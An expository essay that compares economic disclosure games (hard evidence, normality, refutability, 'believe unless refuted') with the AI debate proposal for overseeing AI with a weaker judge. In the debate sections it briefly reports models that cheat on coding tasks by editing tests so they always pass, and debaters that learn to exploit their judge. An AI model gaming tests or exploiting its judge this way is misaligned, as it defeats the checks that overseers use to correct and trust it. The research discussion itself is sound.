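# Evidence conditions in economic disclosure games and decomposable arguments in AI debate

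## Two ways to learn from competing parties

In economics, a disclosure game is a model of a decision maker who has to rely on other people for information. Those people know a fact that matters to the decision, care what the decision maker does, and can show or withhold certain evidence. AI debate is a proposal from AI safety research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for the person judging them, and the winner gets a reward. In both settings, someone tries to learn from better-informed parties who have a stake in the outcome, and much of the hope of succeeding rests on making those parties compete.

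That hope is old, and the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica credit it with motivating freedom of the press, rules on media ownership and the adversarial court system. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined it formally and found it only partly right. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want may not need competition, and competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed one. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker can get by with less prior knowledge and less sophistication.

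### The evidence game

In an evidence game, one or more *senders* know the *state*, the economists' term for the facts at issue. A *receiver* must act without knowing the state, such as by setting a wage, awarding damages, or deciding whether to buy. The senders care about what the receiver does, and in many applications each sender prefers the same action whatever the state is.

That makes mere talk useless. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who wants a ruling for the client in any situation. If the lawyer would say "my client is innocent" in every situation, the judge learns nothing from hearing it. Economists call such communication cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell showed that cheap talk can still help firms partly coordinate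 on which of them should enter a market with room for only one. But those firms share an interest in not entering together, and the lawyer has no such reason to be honest with the judge.

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, use a rare coin to explain what evidence adds. A man on an archaeological expedition either has found the coin (state Y) or has not (state N). If he has it, he can show it, but he can also hide it or get rid of it, and nobody can search every place where it might be. The coin is *hard evidence* because whether he can show it depends on the state, and he alone decides whether to show it. He can say "I found the coin" in either state, but he can show it only in state Y, so showing it rules out N. Nothing he can do rules out Y, because he can fail to show the coin in either state.

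An *evidence structure* is the full list of what each sender can present in each state. Whitmeyer and Zhang (*Mediated Disclosure*, 2026) write M(θ) for the set of messages available in state θ. For the coin, M(Y) = {coin, nothing} and M(N) = {nothing}. The list also determines, for each message m, the set E<sub>m</sub> of states in which the sender could have sent it. This set is {Y} for "coin" and {Y, N} for "nothing". A message is informative if E<sub>m</sub> excludes at least one state. From the message alone, the receiver learns only that the state is in E<sub>m</sub>. To learn more, the receiver has to consider why the sender chose that message and not another.

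What the receiver learns depends on what the sender wants. If a museum pays a reward for the find, the finder shows the coin in state Y, so the museum can safely infer N when he shows nothing. If a tax office will claim half the coin's value, the finder shows nothing in either state, and the tax office learns nothing. Adding a jealous colleague who knows the truth but can only talk does not help. The colleague wants the tax office to believe Y in either state, the finder wants it to believe N, and in state Y the finder can do everything he could have done in N. Although their interests are directly opposed, the truth stays hidden because the finder holds the evidence and does not want to show it.

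Economists predict what the parties will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a strategy for each party such that none of them would do better by changing only its own. Ben-Porath and colleagues work through the classic case, which goes back to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. A worker knows her own productivity and can prove it, and an employer wants to pay her exactly what she is worth. Suppose she is worth 10, 20 or 30 an hour, each equally likely. If every worker kept quiet, the employer would pay the average, 20, so a worker worth 30 would gain by showing her proof. The employer would then pay a silent worker 15, the average of 10 and 20, so a worker worth 20 would show her proof too. The employer could then infer that a silent worker is worth 10. In every equilibrium the employer learns the worker's productivity, even though she is the only sender and has no competitor.

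The result weakens if the wage is fixed at 15, so that the employer only decides whether to hire. In one equilibrium, the employer assumes that anyone who proves nothing is worth 10, so the workers worth 20 and 30 show their proofs and get the job. In another, nobody proves anything and the employer hires everyone, since the average worker is worth 20. The worker worth 30 could prove her value, but she would gain nothing because she is hired anyway. The evidence structure is the same in both equilibria, but in the second the employer pays 15 to a worker worth 10.

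### A debate before a weaker judge

AI debate is a response to a problem in training. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, so someone has to judge which outputs are good. This is hard even for an expert when the output is a large program or a research project, and mistakes are harmful. As Li, Xun and colleagues note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), systems that train on slightly misconfigured programming tasks often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

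Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to help the judge. Two *debaters* see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the *judge*, who is weaker than either debater, decides who won. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so a debater never gains by letting the opponent's lie go unchallenged. Irving and colleagues say openly that the whole proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

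The debaters divide the disputed claim into smaller claims and narrow the dispute to one of them, so the judge does not have to follow the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with code review. One debater, the author, writes a long and complex change to a program. The other, the reviewer, claims that a particular function in it returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library does not behave as the author said. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version running is not the documented one. The reviewer could have attacked any part of the program and has staked the debate on this point, so the judge can settle the debate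 by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Debate also needs something like Bull and Watson's coin. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a flipped coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their own experiment, an image supplied solid evidence. Two agents disputed which handwritten digit it showed, and the judge, an image classifier that works from a handful of pixels, saw only the pixels they revealed. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is very nearly an evidence game, since the image fixes what the agents can reveal, but it is quite different from an argument in ordinary language.

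In ordinary language a debater can make any claim, true or false, so most of a debate is talk rather than hard evidence. The talk carries weight because it might be checked. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) builds a simple model on this idea. Debaters reveal features of the world one at a time, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. The model leaves out lies because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could test and penalise it. The possibility of a single check is enough to make talk behave like hard evidence in this model. This works because the opponent can always spot the lie and the judge's test never errs, which real debates don't guarantee.

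Researchers now train language models by debate, usually with another language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model provides the rewards and stays fixed while the debaters learn. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.) According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), training with a weaker judge has raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, and preventing this remains an open problem.

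### What counts as success

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, want the receiver to have a rule for inferring the state fully and correctly, even with very little information about the senders' preferences or strategies. The employer who sets wages learns the truth but relies on knowing more than that. To assume the worst about a silent worker, the employer has to know that she wants a high wage and not a low one.

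Bull and Watson care about the final outcome, regardless of what anyone comes to believe. For instance, the parties to a contract might write down the outcome they want in each state, then design rules for who speaks, who may present evidence, and how a court responds. The design succeeds if the resulting game has at least one equilibrium that produces the desired outcome in every state, even if it also has bad equilibria. By this standard, the employer with the fixed wage has no problem, since one of the two equilibria leads to the right hires.

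In debate, the judge's beliefs matter mainly because they determine the rewards. The developers want a system that answers correctly, and Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can give its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define success by what training produces. A debate protocol (the rules together with the rewards) succeeds if *every* equilibrium of the game leads the answering debater to correct answers on almost all the questions it faces.

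The step from "some equilibrium" to "every equilibrium" is large, and the hiring example shows why it matters. People who sign a contract can at least discuss which equilibrium they mean to play, but training determines where two neural networks end up, and that could be a bad equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey are similarly strict. They measure how far the winning answer is from the truth, and by default they use the worst case over all equilibria. Li and colleagues go further and require that the debater with the truth on its side should win by playing honestly, whatever the opponent does, on each question and not only on average. Even then, training must be good enough for the debaters to find the winning play. Irving and colleagues hope it will be, citing games such as Go and chess, where systems have succeeded through self-play, improving by competing against copies of themselves.

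The designers of a debate have one advantage over the receiver in an evidence game. Economists usually take the senders' aims as given, so the receiver has to hope they conflict, while a developer can make them conflict by rewarding debaters only for winning. But a debater can be in the same position as the colleague in the coin example, who had every reason to expose the finder and no means of doing it. The debater may even be worse off, since the colleague at least knew whether the coin was there. A sender in the basic evidence game knows the state from the start, while a debater has to work out the answer, and find the flaw in the opponent's case, with limited computing power. Even when interests are opposed, then, the main question for both economists and AI researchers is still what must be provable, by whom and in what portions, for the receiver or judge to learn the truth.

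## Normality: when one disclosure shows everything a party can prove

Normality is a condition on how evidence comes packaged. It holds when a party can always put everything it is able to prove into a single presentation. Bull and Watson define it for each party's *type*, meaning whatever that party privately knows. For a party that knows the whole state, the type is just the state. Writing M(θ), as before, for what the party can present in state θ, the definition is:

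> An evidence structure is **normal** if, for each party and every state θ, there is a message m\*<sub>θ</sub> in M(θ) such that, for every state θ′, if m\*<sub>θ</sub> is in M(θ′), then M(θ) ⊆ M(θ′).

In words, a party that can present m\*<sub>θ</sub> in some state can also present every other message it has in θ. If m\*<sub>θ</sub> doesn't rule out a state θ′, then every message in M(θ) is also available in θ′, so none of them rules out θ′ either. Therefore m\*<sub>θ</sub> rules out every state the party could rule out with any message it has in θ, and Bull and Watson call it *maximal evidence*. They note that normality is essentially the same as Lipman and Seppi's full reports condition.

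Maximal evidence need not be conclusive. In the coin example, the finder's maximal evidence is showing the coin in state Y and showing nothing in state N, even though showing nothing is consistent with both states. The structure is normal because in each state he has one presentation that is as informative as all his presentations together.

A party that may present any combination of its documents always satisfies normality, because it can present all of them. But normality can also hold when the party's choices are limited. Bull and Watson give an example with two documents that both exist in one state and are both missing in the other. If the party can present only one, either document proves that the first state holds. Similarly, a debtor with a receipt and a cancelled cheque loses nothing if the court will look at only one, as long as each exists only if she paid.

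Normality fails when a party holds documents that rule out different states and cannot present them together. In their survey, Ben-Porath and colleagues describe normality as the assumption that presenting evidence has no costs or time limits, and they illustrate its failure with a pianist. Some pianists can play classical music, some blues and some both, but there is time for only one piece. A pianist who can play both can prove either skill but can't prove having both.

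### Two half-proofs

Bull and Watson's own example of a structure that is not normal has the same shape. There are three states and two pieces of evidence, and the party must present exactly one piece:

- M(X) = {Q}
- M(Y) = {Q, R}
- M(Z) = {R}

Showing Q rules out Z, and showing R rules out X. In state Y the party holds both and could prove Y by showing both, but it can show only one. Neither piece is maximal evidence for Y, because Q is also available in X, where R is not, and R is also available in Z, where Q is not. In X and Z the party has only one piece of evidence, so that piece is maximal.

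Now suppose the party wants a prize whatever the state is. One designer wants to award it in X and Y but not in Z. The designer can do this by awarding the prize for showing Q. The party must then show Q in Y, because if showing R won the prize there, it would also win in Z. Another designer wants to award the prize in Y and Z but not in X. That designer has to award it for showing R, so the party must show R in Y.

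So Q has to stand for "the state is Y" under one goal and R under the other. Bull and Watson conclude that without normality, evidence can have no fixed meaning across goals. The evidence structure alone doesn't determine what an honest party should present in Y.

### What a designer gains

A *mechanism* is a set of rules specifying what the parties may say or present and what outcome follows. In the standard theory, which leaves out evidence, if some mechanism achieves a goal in equilibrium, then so does one that simply asks each party what it knows and makes honesty an equilibrium. This result, the *revelation principle*, means that designers don't have to search through every possible set of rules. Hard evidence complicates this because a party can present only the evidence it has, and nobody else can present that evidence on its behalf.

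Bull and Watson prove two versions of the principle for evidence. They begin with static mechanisms, in which everyone speaks and presents evidence at the same time. The *weak revelation result* holds without any condition on the evidence. If a static mechanism can achieve a goal, then so can one in which each party truthfully reports its type and presents some piece of evidence. The right piece may depend on the goal, as it does in state Y.

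The *strong revelation result* is that, under normality, the designer can always ask for a truthful report together with maximal evidence, whatever the goal. Suppose a mechanism works and has an equilibrium in which the party presents some message m in state θ. The designer can change the rules so that the party instead presents its maximal evidence m\*<sub>θ</sub> and gets the outcome that m used to bring. A party in another state θ′ can imitate this only if it has m\*<sub>θ</sub>, and normality guarantees that it then also has m. It could therefore have imitated the party in θ under the old rules and received the same outcome. Since it would not have gained from doing so then, it does not gain under the new rules.

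This argument fails in the Q/R example. If the first designer asked for R instead of Q in state Y, the party in Z could imitate state Y, which it couldn't do before.

According to Ben-Porath and colleagues' survey, a designer facing a single party under normality still has to check two things. First, if the party in state θ holds the maximal evidence for another state θ′, it must not prefer the outcome meant for θ′ to the one meant for θ. Second, the designer needs a response to any message that is not maximal evidence for any state. In every state where the party can send such a message, the response must be no better for the party than the outcome meant for that state.

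The coin example has only one pair to check, because the finder in state Y can choose to show nothing, which is the maximal evidence for N. The museum's plan passes because in Y he prefers the reward, but the tax office's plan fails because he would rather show nothing and pay no tax.

### Declarations in place of evidence

Green and Laffont (1986) used a simpler model in which a party just declares the state, and the true state limits which declarations it can make. Under normality, we can translate a hard-evidence model into this one by letting a party in state θ declare θ′ exactly when it holds the maximal evidence for θ′.

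Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* requires that if a party in θ can declare θ′, it can also declare everything that a party in θ′ can declare. They showed that designers can restrict attention to truthful declarations if and only if this condition holds. Under the translation, normality guarantees this condition, because a party that holds the maximal evidence for θ′ holds all the evidence available in θ′.

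The condition fails in the Q/R example. If showing Q counts as declaring Y, a party in X can declare Y and a party in Y can declare Z, but a party in X cannot declare Z. Counting R as the declaration of Y causes the same problem with X and Z swapped.

Even under normality, the translation can lose something. Bull and Watson show this with an abstract example, which a language school can illustrate. Each new student speaks either French or German. The school wants to put students in the class for the language they don't know, but the students would prefer the easy class in the language they already speak. Students can prove which language they speak by speaking it, or they can say nothing.

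The structure is normal, since speaking the language is maximal evidence. In the declaration model, no student can lie, because declaring "I speak French" requires speaking French, which a German speaker cannot do. The school's plan still fails because the school has to put silent students in one of the two classes, and students who speak that class's language will stay silent to get the class they want.

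A designer can get around this problem when there are two or more parties who all know the state. If one party presents something that matches no declaration, the designer ignores it and goes by what the others declare. Bull and Watson prove that the same goals are then achievable in the declaration model and the evidence model. The school can't use this method because it has nobody else to ask.

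They handle such cases by treating silence as a separate declaration. They call a structure *strongly normal* if it is normal and each party has *minimal evidence*, something it can present in every state, such as silence. The declaration model gives the right answers once it includes one extra declaration that is open to everyone. The extra declaration is unnecessary if there is some state whose maximal evidence the party can present whatever the true state is. In the coin example that state is N, and silence already amounts to declaring it.

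### Maximal evidence can stay hidden

Normality concerns only what a party can prove, and a party with maximal evidence may still want to hide it. The revelation results do not change this, because they apply only to goals that some mechanism already achieves. The tax office still has no way to tax the find. It can get a truthful report from the finder if it collects nothing in either state, but only because his answer then makes no difference to him.

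The wage example has a similar limit once having proof depends on luck. In a model that a survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues traces to a 1985 paper by Dye, some senders can prove their type and others have no evidence. Suppose that only half the workers at each of the three levels have proof. The structure is normal, since each worker's maximal evidence is her proof if she has one and silence otherwise.

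In equilibrium, the workers worth 20 and 30 show their proofs if they have them. The silent workers are then everyone worth 10, half of those worth 20 and half of those worth 30, and their average worth is 17.5. A worker worth 10 who has proof hides it and earns 17.5, the same as a worker worth 30 who has no proof. Skeptical inference no longer leads to full disclosure, because a silent worker may have no proof to show.

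*Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004) works out what such incentives mean for courts. Bull and Watson start with documents because a court acts on what the parties choose to show it, whereas economists who study contracts usually start with a list of facts that a court can verify. In their basic model, two parties know the state and each can present any selection of its documents, so normality holds. The contract specifies what one party must pay the other for each set of documents the court might see.

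In one of Bull and Watson's examples, a debtor and a creditor dispute whether the debtor has paid. If she has, she can present a receipt and a cancelled cheque. If she has not, the creditor can present a bank notice that her cheque bounced. Each side can also find a friendly witness, whatever happened. Bull and Watson call the witnesses' testimony *cheap documents* because it is available in every state, and it does not widen the set of achievable payments. Presenting the receipt is *positive evidence* of payment, and not presenting it is *negative evidence* of non-payment. The court can rely on the negative evidence only if the debtor would have wanted to present the receipt if she had it.

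Their main theorem is that a contract can pay a party more in state a than in state b only if that party has a document that exists in a but not in b, or the opponent has one that exists in b but not in a. Conversely, if a schedule of payments meets this condition for every pair of states, some contract produces those payments.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that neither document exists, and consider the combination in which party 1 presents what it would in state a and party 2 presents what it would in state b. In b, party 1 could produce this combination by switching to its presentation from a. It chooses not to, so it must do at least as well in b as under the combination. In a, party 2 could produce the combination by switching to its presentation from b, and it also chooses not to. Because payments sum to zero, party 1 does at least as well under the combination as in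 a. Party 1 therefore gets at least as much in b as in a.

The theorem explains the difference between the museum and the tax office. The finder has a document that exists only in Y, so a contract can pay him more in Y than in N, but never less. The tax office could succeed if the jealous colleague had a photograph that existed only in Y. Bull and Watson show that if each party held copies of the other's documents, it would not matter who benefits from a document, since whoever gains from it would present it. Courts seek a similar effect by ordering parties to hand over documents, but a court that does not know the state cannot tell a party that is hiding a document from one that never had it.

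Because the payments sum to zero, all equilibria in this model lead to the same payments, so it makes no difference whether a result requires some equilibrium or every equilibrium to achieve the intended payments. The zero-sum assumption also matters for cheap documents. *Cheap messages in court*, a reply to Bull and Watson, shows that allowing cheap messages and letting the court impose outcomes that leave both parties worse off can together widen the set of achievable outcomes, though neither change does so alone.

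### Designing without normality

*Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) drops normality by treating the presentation of evidence as an action instead of a kind of message. It lets every party present every piece of evidence, but attaches a prohibitive penalty to presenting evidence the party does not have. Roger Myerson's general revelation principle (1982) then applies directly. Under that principle, a party reports its type, the designer recommends what evidence to present, and the rules make it worthwhile for the party to report honestly and follow the recommendation. Designers can therefore work out what is achievable without assuming normality or the nested range condition.

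This approach makes explicit an assumption in earlier work about whether a contract can bind a party to present particular evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz call evidence *controllable* if a contract can do this. Bull and Watson assume that evidence is not controllable, since the parties in their model are always free to present something else.

Control would solve the language school's problem. The school could offer students exactly two contracts: the German class with proof of French, or the French class with proof of German. A German speaker would like the German class but cannot give the required proof of French, and can no longer stay silent.

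Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz identify two conditions, either of which makes control worthless:

- Every piece of evidence is maximal for some type. The school would meet this condition if some students spoke neither language, because silence would be maximal evidence for them. The school would then have to place those students somewhere, and anyone could imitate them.
- Some outcome is the worst one for every type. If all students dreaded being turned away, the school could turn away anyone who stayed silent and would not need a binding contract.

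They also show that the nested range condition implies normality and requires every piece of evidence to be maximal for some type. The original school example satisfies normality but not the nested range condition, because silence is not maximal evidence for any type.

Without normality, a designer may need to request evidence at random. Suppose the designer wants to award the prize in the Q/R example only in state Y. A single report with a single disclosure can't achieve this, because anything the party presents in Y could also be presented in X or Z. Ben-Porath and colleagues' survey describes a solution that builds on work by Glazer and Rubinstein. The party first reports the state. If it reports Y, the designer tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for Q or R, then pays $1 for the right evidence and imposes a $10 fine for anything else. A party in X that reported Y would win $1 half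 the time and lose $10 half the time, for an average loss of $4.50. A party in Y can meet either request, so its willingness to face the coin toss shows that it has both Q and R.

Such large fines are unnatural in many settings, according to the survey itself. Under normality, this trick is unnecessary if evidence is controllable. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that randomising then does not help to achieve any goal that specifies a definite outcome for each type. If evidence is not controllable, randomising over outcomes can still help to deter disobedience, even under normality, unless either of the two conditions that make control worthless also holds.

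All of these models treat a party's evidence as a fixed feature of its type. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study senders who have to search for evidence and cannot be sure what they will find. In one example, a company division that wants more funding for a new product can test a prototype or do market research, then choose which results to show.

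In the general procedure for such cases, the sender reports its type, the designer recommends a way to search, and the sender searches and reports what it found. The designer then asks for one item, the sender presents an item, and the designer decides. Normality shortens this procedure. In the new setting, it requires that every collection of evidence M that a sender might end up with contain an item m\* that is found only in collections that include all of M. The designer can then always ask for m\*, so the sender no longer has to report what it found and the designer no longer has to choose a request.

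For example, suppose a worker who scores 80 on a test could have deliberately scored anything lower. The score of 80 is her maximal evidence, and the designer can ask for it whether the worker wants to look strong or weak.

When chance determines which items a sender has, an item can prove the state without being maximal evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a sender in state A always finds item m<sub>1</sub> and half the time also finds m<sub>2</sub>, while a sender in state B finds only m<sub>2</sub>. Showing m<sub>1</sub> proves A, but it is not maximal for a sender who has both items, because a sender with only m<sub>1</sub> can show it too. Showing both would also prove that the sender has m<sub>2</sub>, though it would add nothing about the state.

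That difference matters even if the designer cares only about the state. Suppose that the designer must say yes or no:

- If the sender always wants a yes, and the designer wants to say yes in A and no in B, the designer must ask a sender with both items for m<sub>1</sub>. A sender in B could imitate anyone who showed m<sub>2</sub>.
- Suppose instead that the sender wants a yes in A but a no in B, and that the designer wants to say yes half the time in A and always in B. The designer can say no to m<sub>1</sub> and yes to m<sub>2</sub>, so a sender in A who has both items shows m<sub>2</sub>.

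As with Q and R, the right request depends on the goal, since asking for m<sub>1</sub> would make the second plan fail. A sender in B is supposed to get a yes but doesn't want one, so anyone who shows m<sub>2</sub> must get a yes, whatever they say with it. A sender in A with both items would then show m<sub>1</sub> only if they also got a yes for doing so. But then a sender in A with only m<sub>1</sub> could claim to have both and get a yes too, so the answer in A would always be yes.

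The shorter procedure can work without normality. In another example from the paper, a sender in state A always has both items, while a sender in B has only m<sub>1</sub> with a probability below one half and only m<sub>2</sub> otherwise. Normality fails, but the designer can always ask a sender who reports being in A and having both items to show m<sub>1</sub>, which a sender in B is less likely to have. This works only because of the particular probabilities and which items a sender might find in each state. If the designer knows only which collections of evidence are possible, normality is necessary and sufficient for the shorter procedure to be safe.

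## Partial provability: how little evidence is enough for the truth to come out

Under normality, one presentation can include everything a party is able to prove. Lipman and Seppi ask what a receiver can learn when a presentation includes much less. In their model, several senders know the state, have the same evidence available, and speak in turn. They can prove some things about the state but often can't prove what it is. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992), an earlier version, gives lobbying, advertising, political debates and trials as examples.

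Lipman and Seppi call their standard of success *robust inference*, which requires a rule that finds the true state with little knowledge of the senders. Bull and Watson note that this standard is stronger than their own, because one rule has to work across a wide range of preferences. Lipman and Seppi find that surprisingly little provability is needed if the receiver knows only that the senders' preferences conflict.

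### A claim and a single exclusion

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives an example with two debaters, who could be lawyers in a damages case. Both lawyers know the right award, which is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff's lawyer always wants a higher award and the defence lawyer a lower one. The plaintiff's lawyer has no evidence. The defence lawyer can rule out any single wrong number, so if the damages are 600, he can prove that they are not 599, or that they are not 900.

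Suppose the judge has time for two messages. Taking both from the defence lawyer would reveal little about the true state, even though he has all the evidence. Some pair of exclusions leads to the lowest award, and he will present that pair whenever he can. He can do so in at least 998 of the 1,000 states, so the judge makes the same award in all of them. Even if the lawyer presented 500 exclusions, at least 500 states would lead to the same award.

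The judge does much better by letting the plaintiff's lawyer name a number first. The defence lawyer then presents one exclusion and names a number too. If the exclusion rules out the plaintiff's number, the judge awards the defence's number. Otherwise, the judge awards the plaintiff's. If the damages are 600 and the plaintiff's lawyer says 600, the defence lawyer cannot rule it out, and the award is 600. If the plaintiff's lawyer says 900, the defence lawyer rules out 900 and names 1, and the award is 1. Understating the damages doesn't help the plaintiff either, so the plaintiff's lawyer tells the truth. The judge learns more from this one unsupported claim than from 500 pieces of evidence, because the defence lawyer could have refuted the claim if it were false.

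In a variant, the judge responds to a refutation by drawing the worst possible conclusion for the plaintiff's lawyer. This also works, but the judge has to know which lawyer wants what. In Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), the refuter names the new number, and the judge needs to know neither the lawyers' preferences nor the range of possible damages. The lawyers do have to speak in turn, because the judge could not learn the truth this way if both spoke at once.

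The judge's conclusion after a refutation will usually be false. In the example, the judge awards 1 when the damages are 600, because nobody speaks after the defence lawyer to correct him. This is harmless in equilibrium, where the plaintiff's lawyer never makes a claim that the defence lawyer can refute. But if the plaintiff's lawyer mistakenly said 601, the award would also be 1. The rule relies on the first speaker knowing the state exactly, and an AI debater that has to work out its answer may not.

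### Believe unless refuted

Lipman and Seppi's general rule goes by the name "believe unless refuted". In Lipman's restatement, which modifies their model slightly, there can be any number of senders, who all have the same messages M(θ) in state θ. The order of speaking may depend on what people say, as long as everyone gets at least one turn. On each turn, a sender names a state and presents one piece of evidence. The receiver then proceeds as follows:

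1. Accept the first claim provisionally, if the evidence presented with it meets a burden of proof.
2. Keep that claim until a sender refutes it, by presenting evidence that could not exist if the claim were true.
3. When that happens, provisionally accept the refuter's own claim, if the refuter's evidence also meets the burden of proof for it. A later sender may refute this claim in turn.
4. After the last turn, believe the claim that is still standing.

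The burden of proof deals with false claims that nobody can refute. Suppose a company can prove that it earned at least a certain amount by showing the money, but can never prove that it has no more hidden away. If it earned $3 million, no evidence can refute a claim that it earned $4 million, because it could show all the same evidence if it had earned $4 million. So the receiver requires anyone who claims $4 million to show $4 million.

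In general, a sender who claims θ must rule out every state in which the available evidence is only a part of what is available in θ. The messages that do this form the set

B(θ) = {m in M(θ) : m is not in M(θ′) for any θ′ with M(θ′) ⊊ M(θ)},

where ⊊ means "is contained in, but not equal to". In the company example, the only message in B(4) is showing the full $4 million. If both lawyers in the damages case could rule out one wrong number, any exclusion would meet the burden for any true claim, because no state's evidence is part of another's.

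A sender might also name a state without meeting the burden. The receiver then treats the statement as a claim of some other state that the evidence does support. The receiver can use any method to pick that state, provided the senders know the method in advance.

The condition on the evidence is as follows:

> An evidence structure satisfies **refutability** if, for every two different states θ and θ′, either M(θ) ⊊ M(θ′) or some message in B(θ) is not in M(θ′).

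Let θ be the true state and θ′ a false claim. If M(θ) ⊊ M(θ′), nobody can refute θ′ or meet the burden of proof for it. Otherwise, some single piece of evidence must both refute θ′ and meet the burden of proof for θ.

Lipman proves that if refutability holds and the senders' preferences conflict, *every* equilibrium leads the receiver to the true state. This version establishes sufficiency, while Lipman and Seppi's article gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a robust rule to exist.

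The proof supposes that the true state is θ but that in some equilibrium the receiver believes θ′. Because preferences conflict, at least one sender would rather have the receiver believe θ. When that sender's turn comes, some false claim θ″ may be standing. Whoever made that claim presented evidence from B(θ″), and that evidence must be available in the true state θ. So M(θ) cannot be a proper subset of M(θ″), since evidence in B(θ″) would then have ruled out θ.

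Refutability now guarantees the sender a message that refutes θ″ and meets the burden for θ. The sender presents it and claims θ. Nobody can refute that claim later, because all the evidence anyone has exists in θ. The receiver therefore ends up believing θ, as this sender prefers, so the sender would never have accepted θ′.

The argument shows slightly more than the theorem states. On any turn, any sender can make the truth prevail, whatever the others have said or will say. This resembles Li and colleagues' standard for AI debate. It requires the receiver to understand the evidence very well. The receiver doesn't need to know the senders' motives, but to apply the burden of proof it must know what a sender could have shown in each state.

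### How weak the condition is

Refutability requires little evidence when a state consists of many separate facts. Lipman's example has N signals, and a debater can demonstrate any k of them. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and proving one fact still leaves 512. But any false description of the state gets at least one fact wrong, so proving one fact is enough to refute it.

The full reports condition, or normality, requires more than refutability. In the damages case, all the available exclusions together would prove the true number, but the lawyer can present only one of them, so full reports fails even though refutability holds.

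The converse holds if no two states have the same evidence. A sender's maximal evidence for θ rules out every state that lacks some of the evidence available in θ. It therefore meets the burden of proof for θ and refutes any false claim that needs refuting.

The proviso about identical evidence is unavoidable. If the senders have the same evidence and want the same things in two states, they face the same game in both. The receiver then cannot tell the states apart, whatever rule it uses to interpret what the senders say.

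Different evidence in every state is not enough, however. In the previous section's example of two half-proofs, a party could show Q in state X, R in state Z, and either one in state Y. X and Z each offer only part of the evidence available in Y, so a sender who claims Y must rule out both states with one message. Neither Q nor R does that, so B(Y) is empty and refutability fails.

With two senders who present one item each, no other rule would be robust either. Suppose the first sender wants the receiver to believe Y, and the second prefers X or Z. In state X, whatever the first sender says while showing Q, the second must have a reply that also shows Q and keeps the receiver from concluding Y. Otherwise the first sender could convince the receiver of Y when it is false. But the second sender can give the same reply in state Y. The same holds for R, so the receiver never learns that the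 state is Y, even though the two senders together could have proved it.

### Where the conflict comes in

The proof uses conflicting preferences only once, to find a sender who prefers the truth to a given mistake. The requirement is that for any two actions the receiver might take, some sender strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second.

With two senders, this means that they rank the possible actions in opposite orders. With three or more, no two of them need to have opposite rankings. Suppose three department heads advise on which of three projects to fund. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Any two of the heads agree on something. For example, the first two both prefer B to C. Yet for every pair of projects, each project has at least one head who prefers it to the other. So if the wrong project is about to be funded, at least one head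 will prefer the right one and want to correct the mistake.

If the senders' interests align, they can have equally good evidence and not use it. Suppose both lawyers in the damages case secretly wanted a high award. The plaintiff's lawyer would say 1,000, the defence lawyer would rule out some irrelevant number, and the judge would award 1,000 whatever the actual damages were.

A partial overlap of interests can also be enough to hide the truth. Two lobbyists might disagree about how large a subsidy an industry should get, but both prefer a small subsidy to none. Each would expose the other's exaggerations. But if both had evidence showing that no subsidy was justified, neither would have a reason to refute a claim that a small one was.

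Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, observes that a receiver with only one sender cannot use the rule. The receiver must instead rely on skepticism, as the employer did with silent workers. Mathis gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a fully revealing equilibrium to exist with one sender. First, for any set of states the sender proves, the receiver must be able to make a worst-case inference, one that no sender whose true state is in that set would prefer to having the truth known. Second, in each state, the sender must be able to prove, with a message distinct to that state, a set for which the true state is the worst-case inference.

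These conditions are far more demanding than refutability. If the defence lawyer were the only speaker and the damages were 600, he would have to prove that they were at most 600, because the worst case for him in any set of numbers is the highest one. That means ruling out 400 numbers at once. The judge would also have to know that he wanted a low award. When an opponent spoke first, the lawyer only needed to be able to rule out one number.

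### When each party has its own secret

Lipman and Seppi's senders can correct each other because they all know the same state. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) drops that assumption. Each player privately knows their own type, and all players disclose evidence about their types publicly and simultaneously before playing a game, such as a vote. There need not be a separate receiver. Nobody else can refute what a player says about their own type, so the other players have to rely on skepticism.

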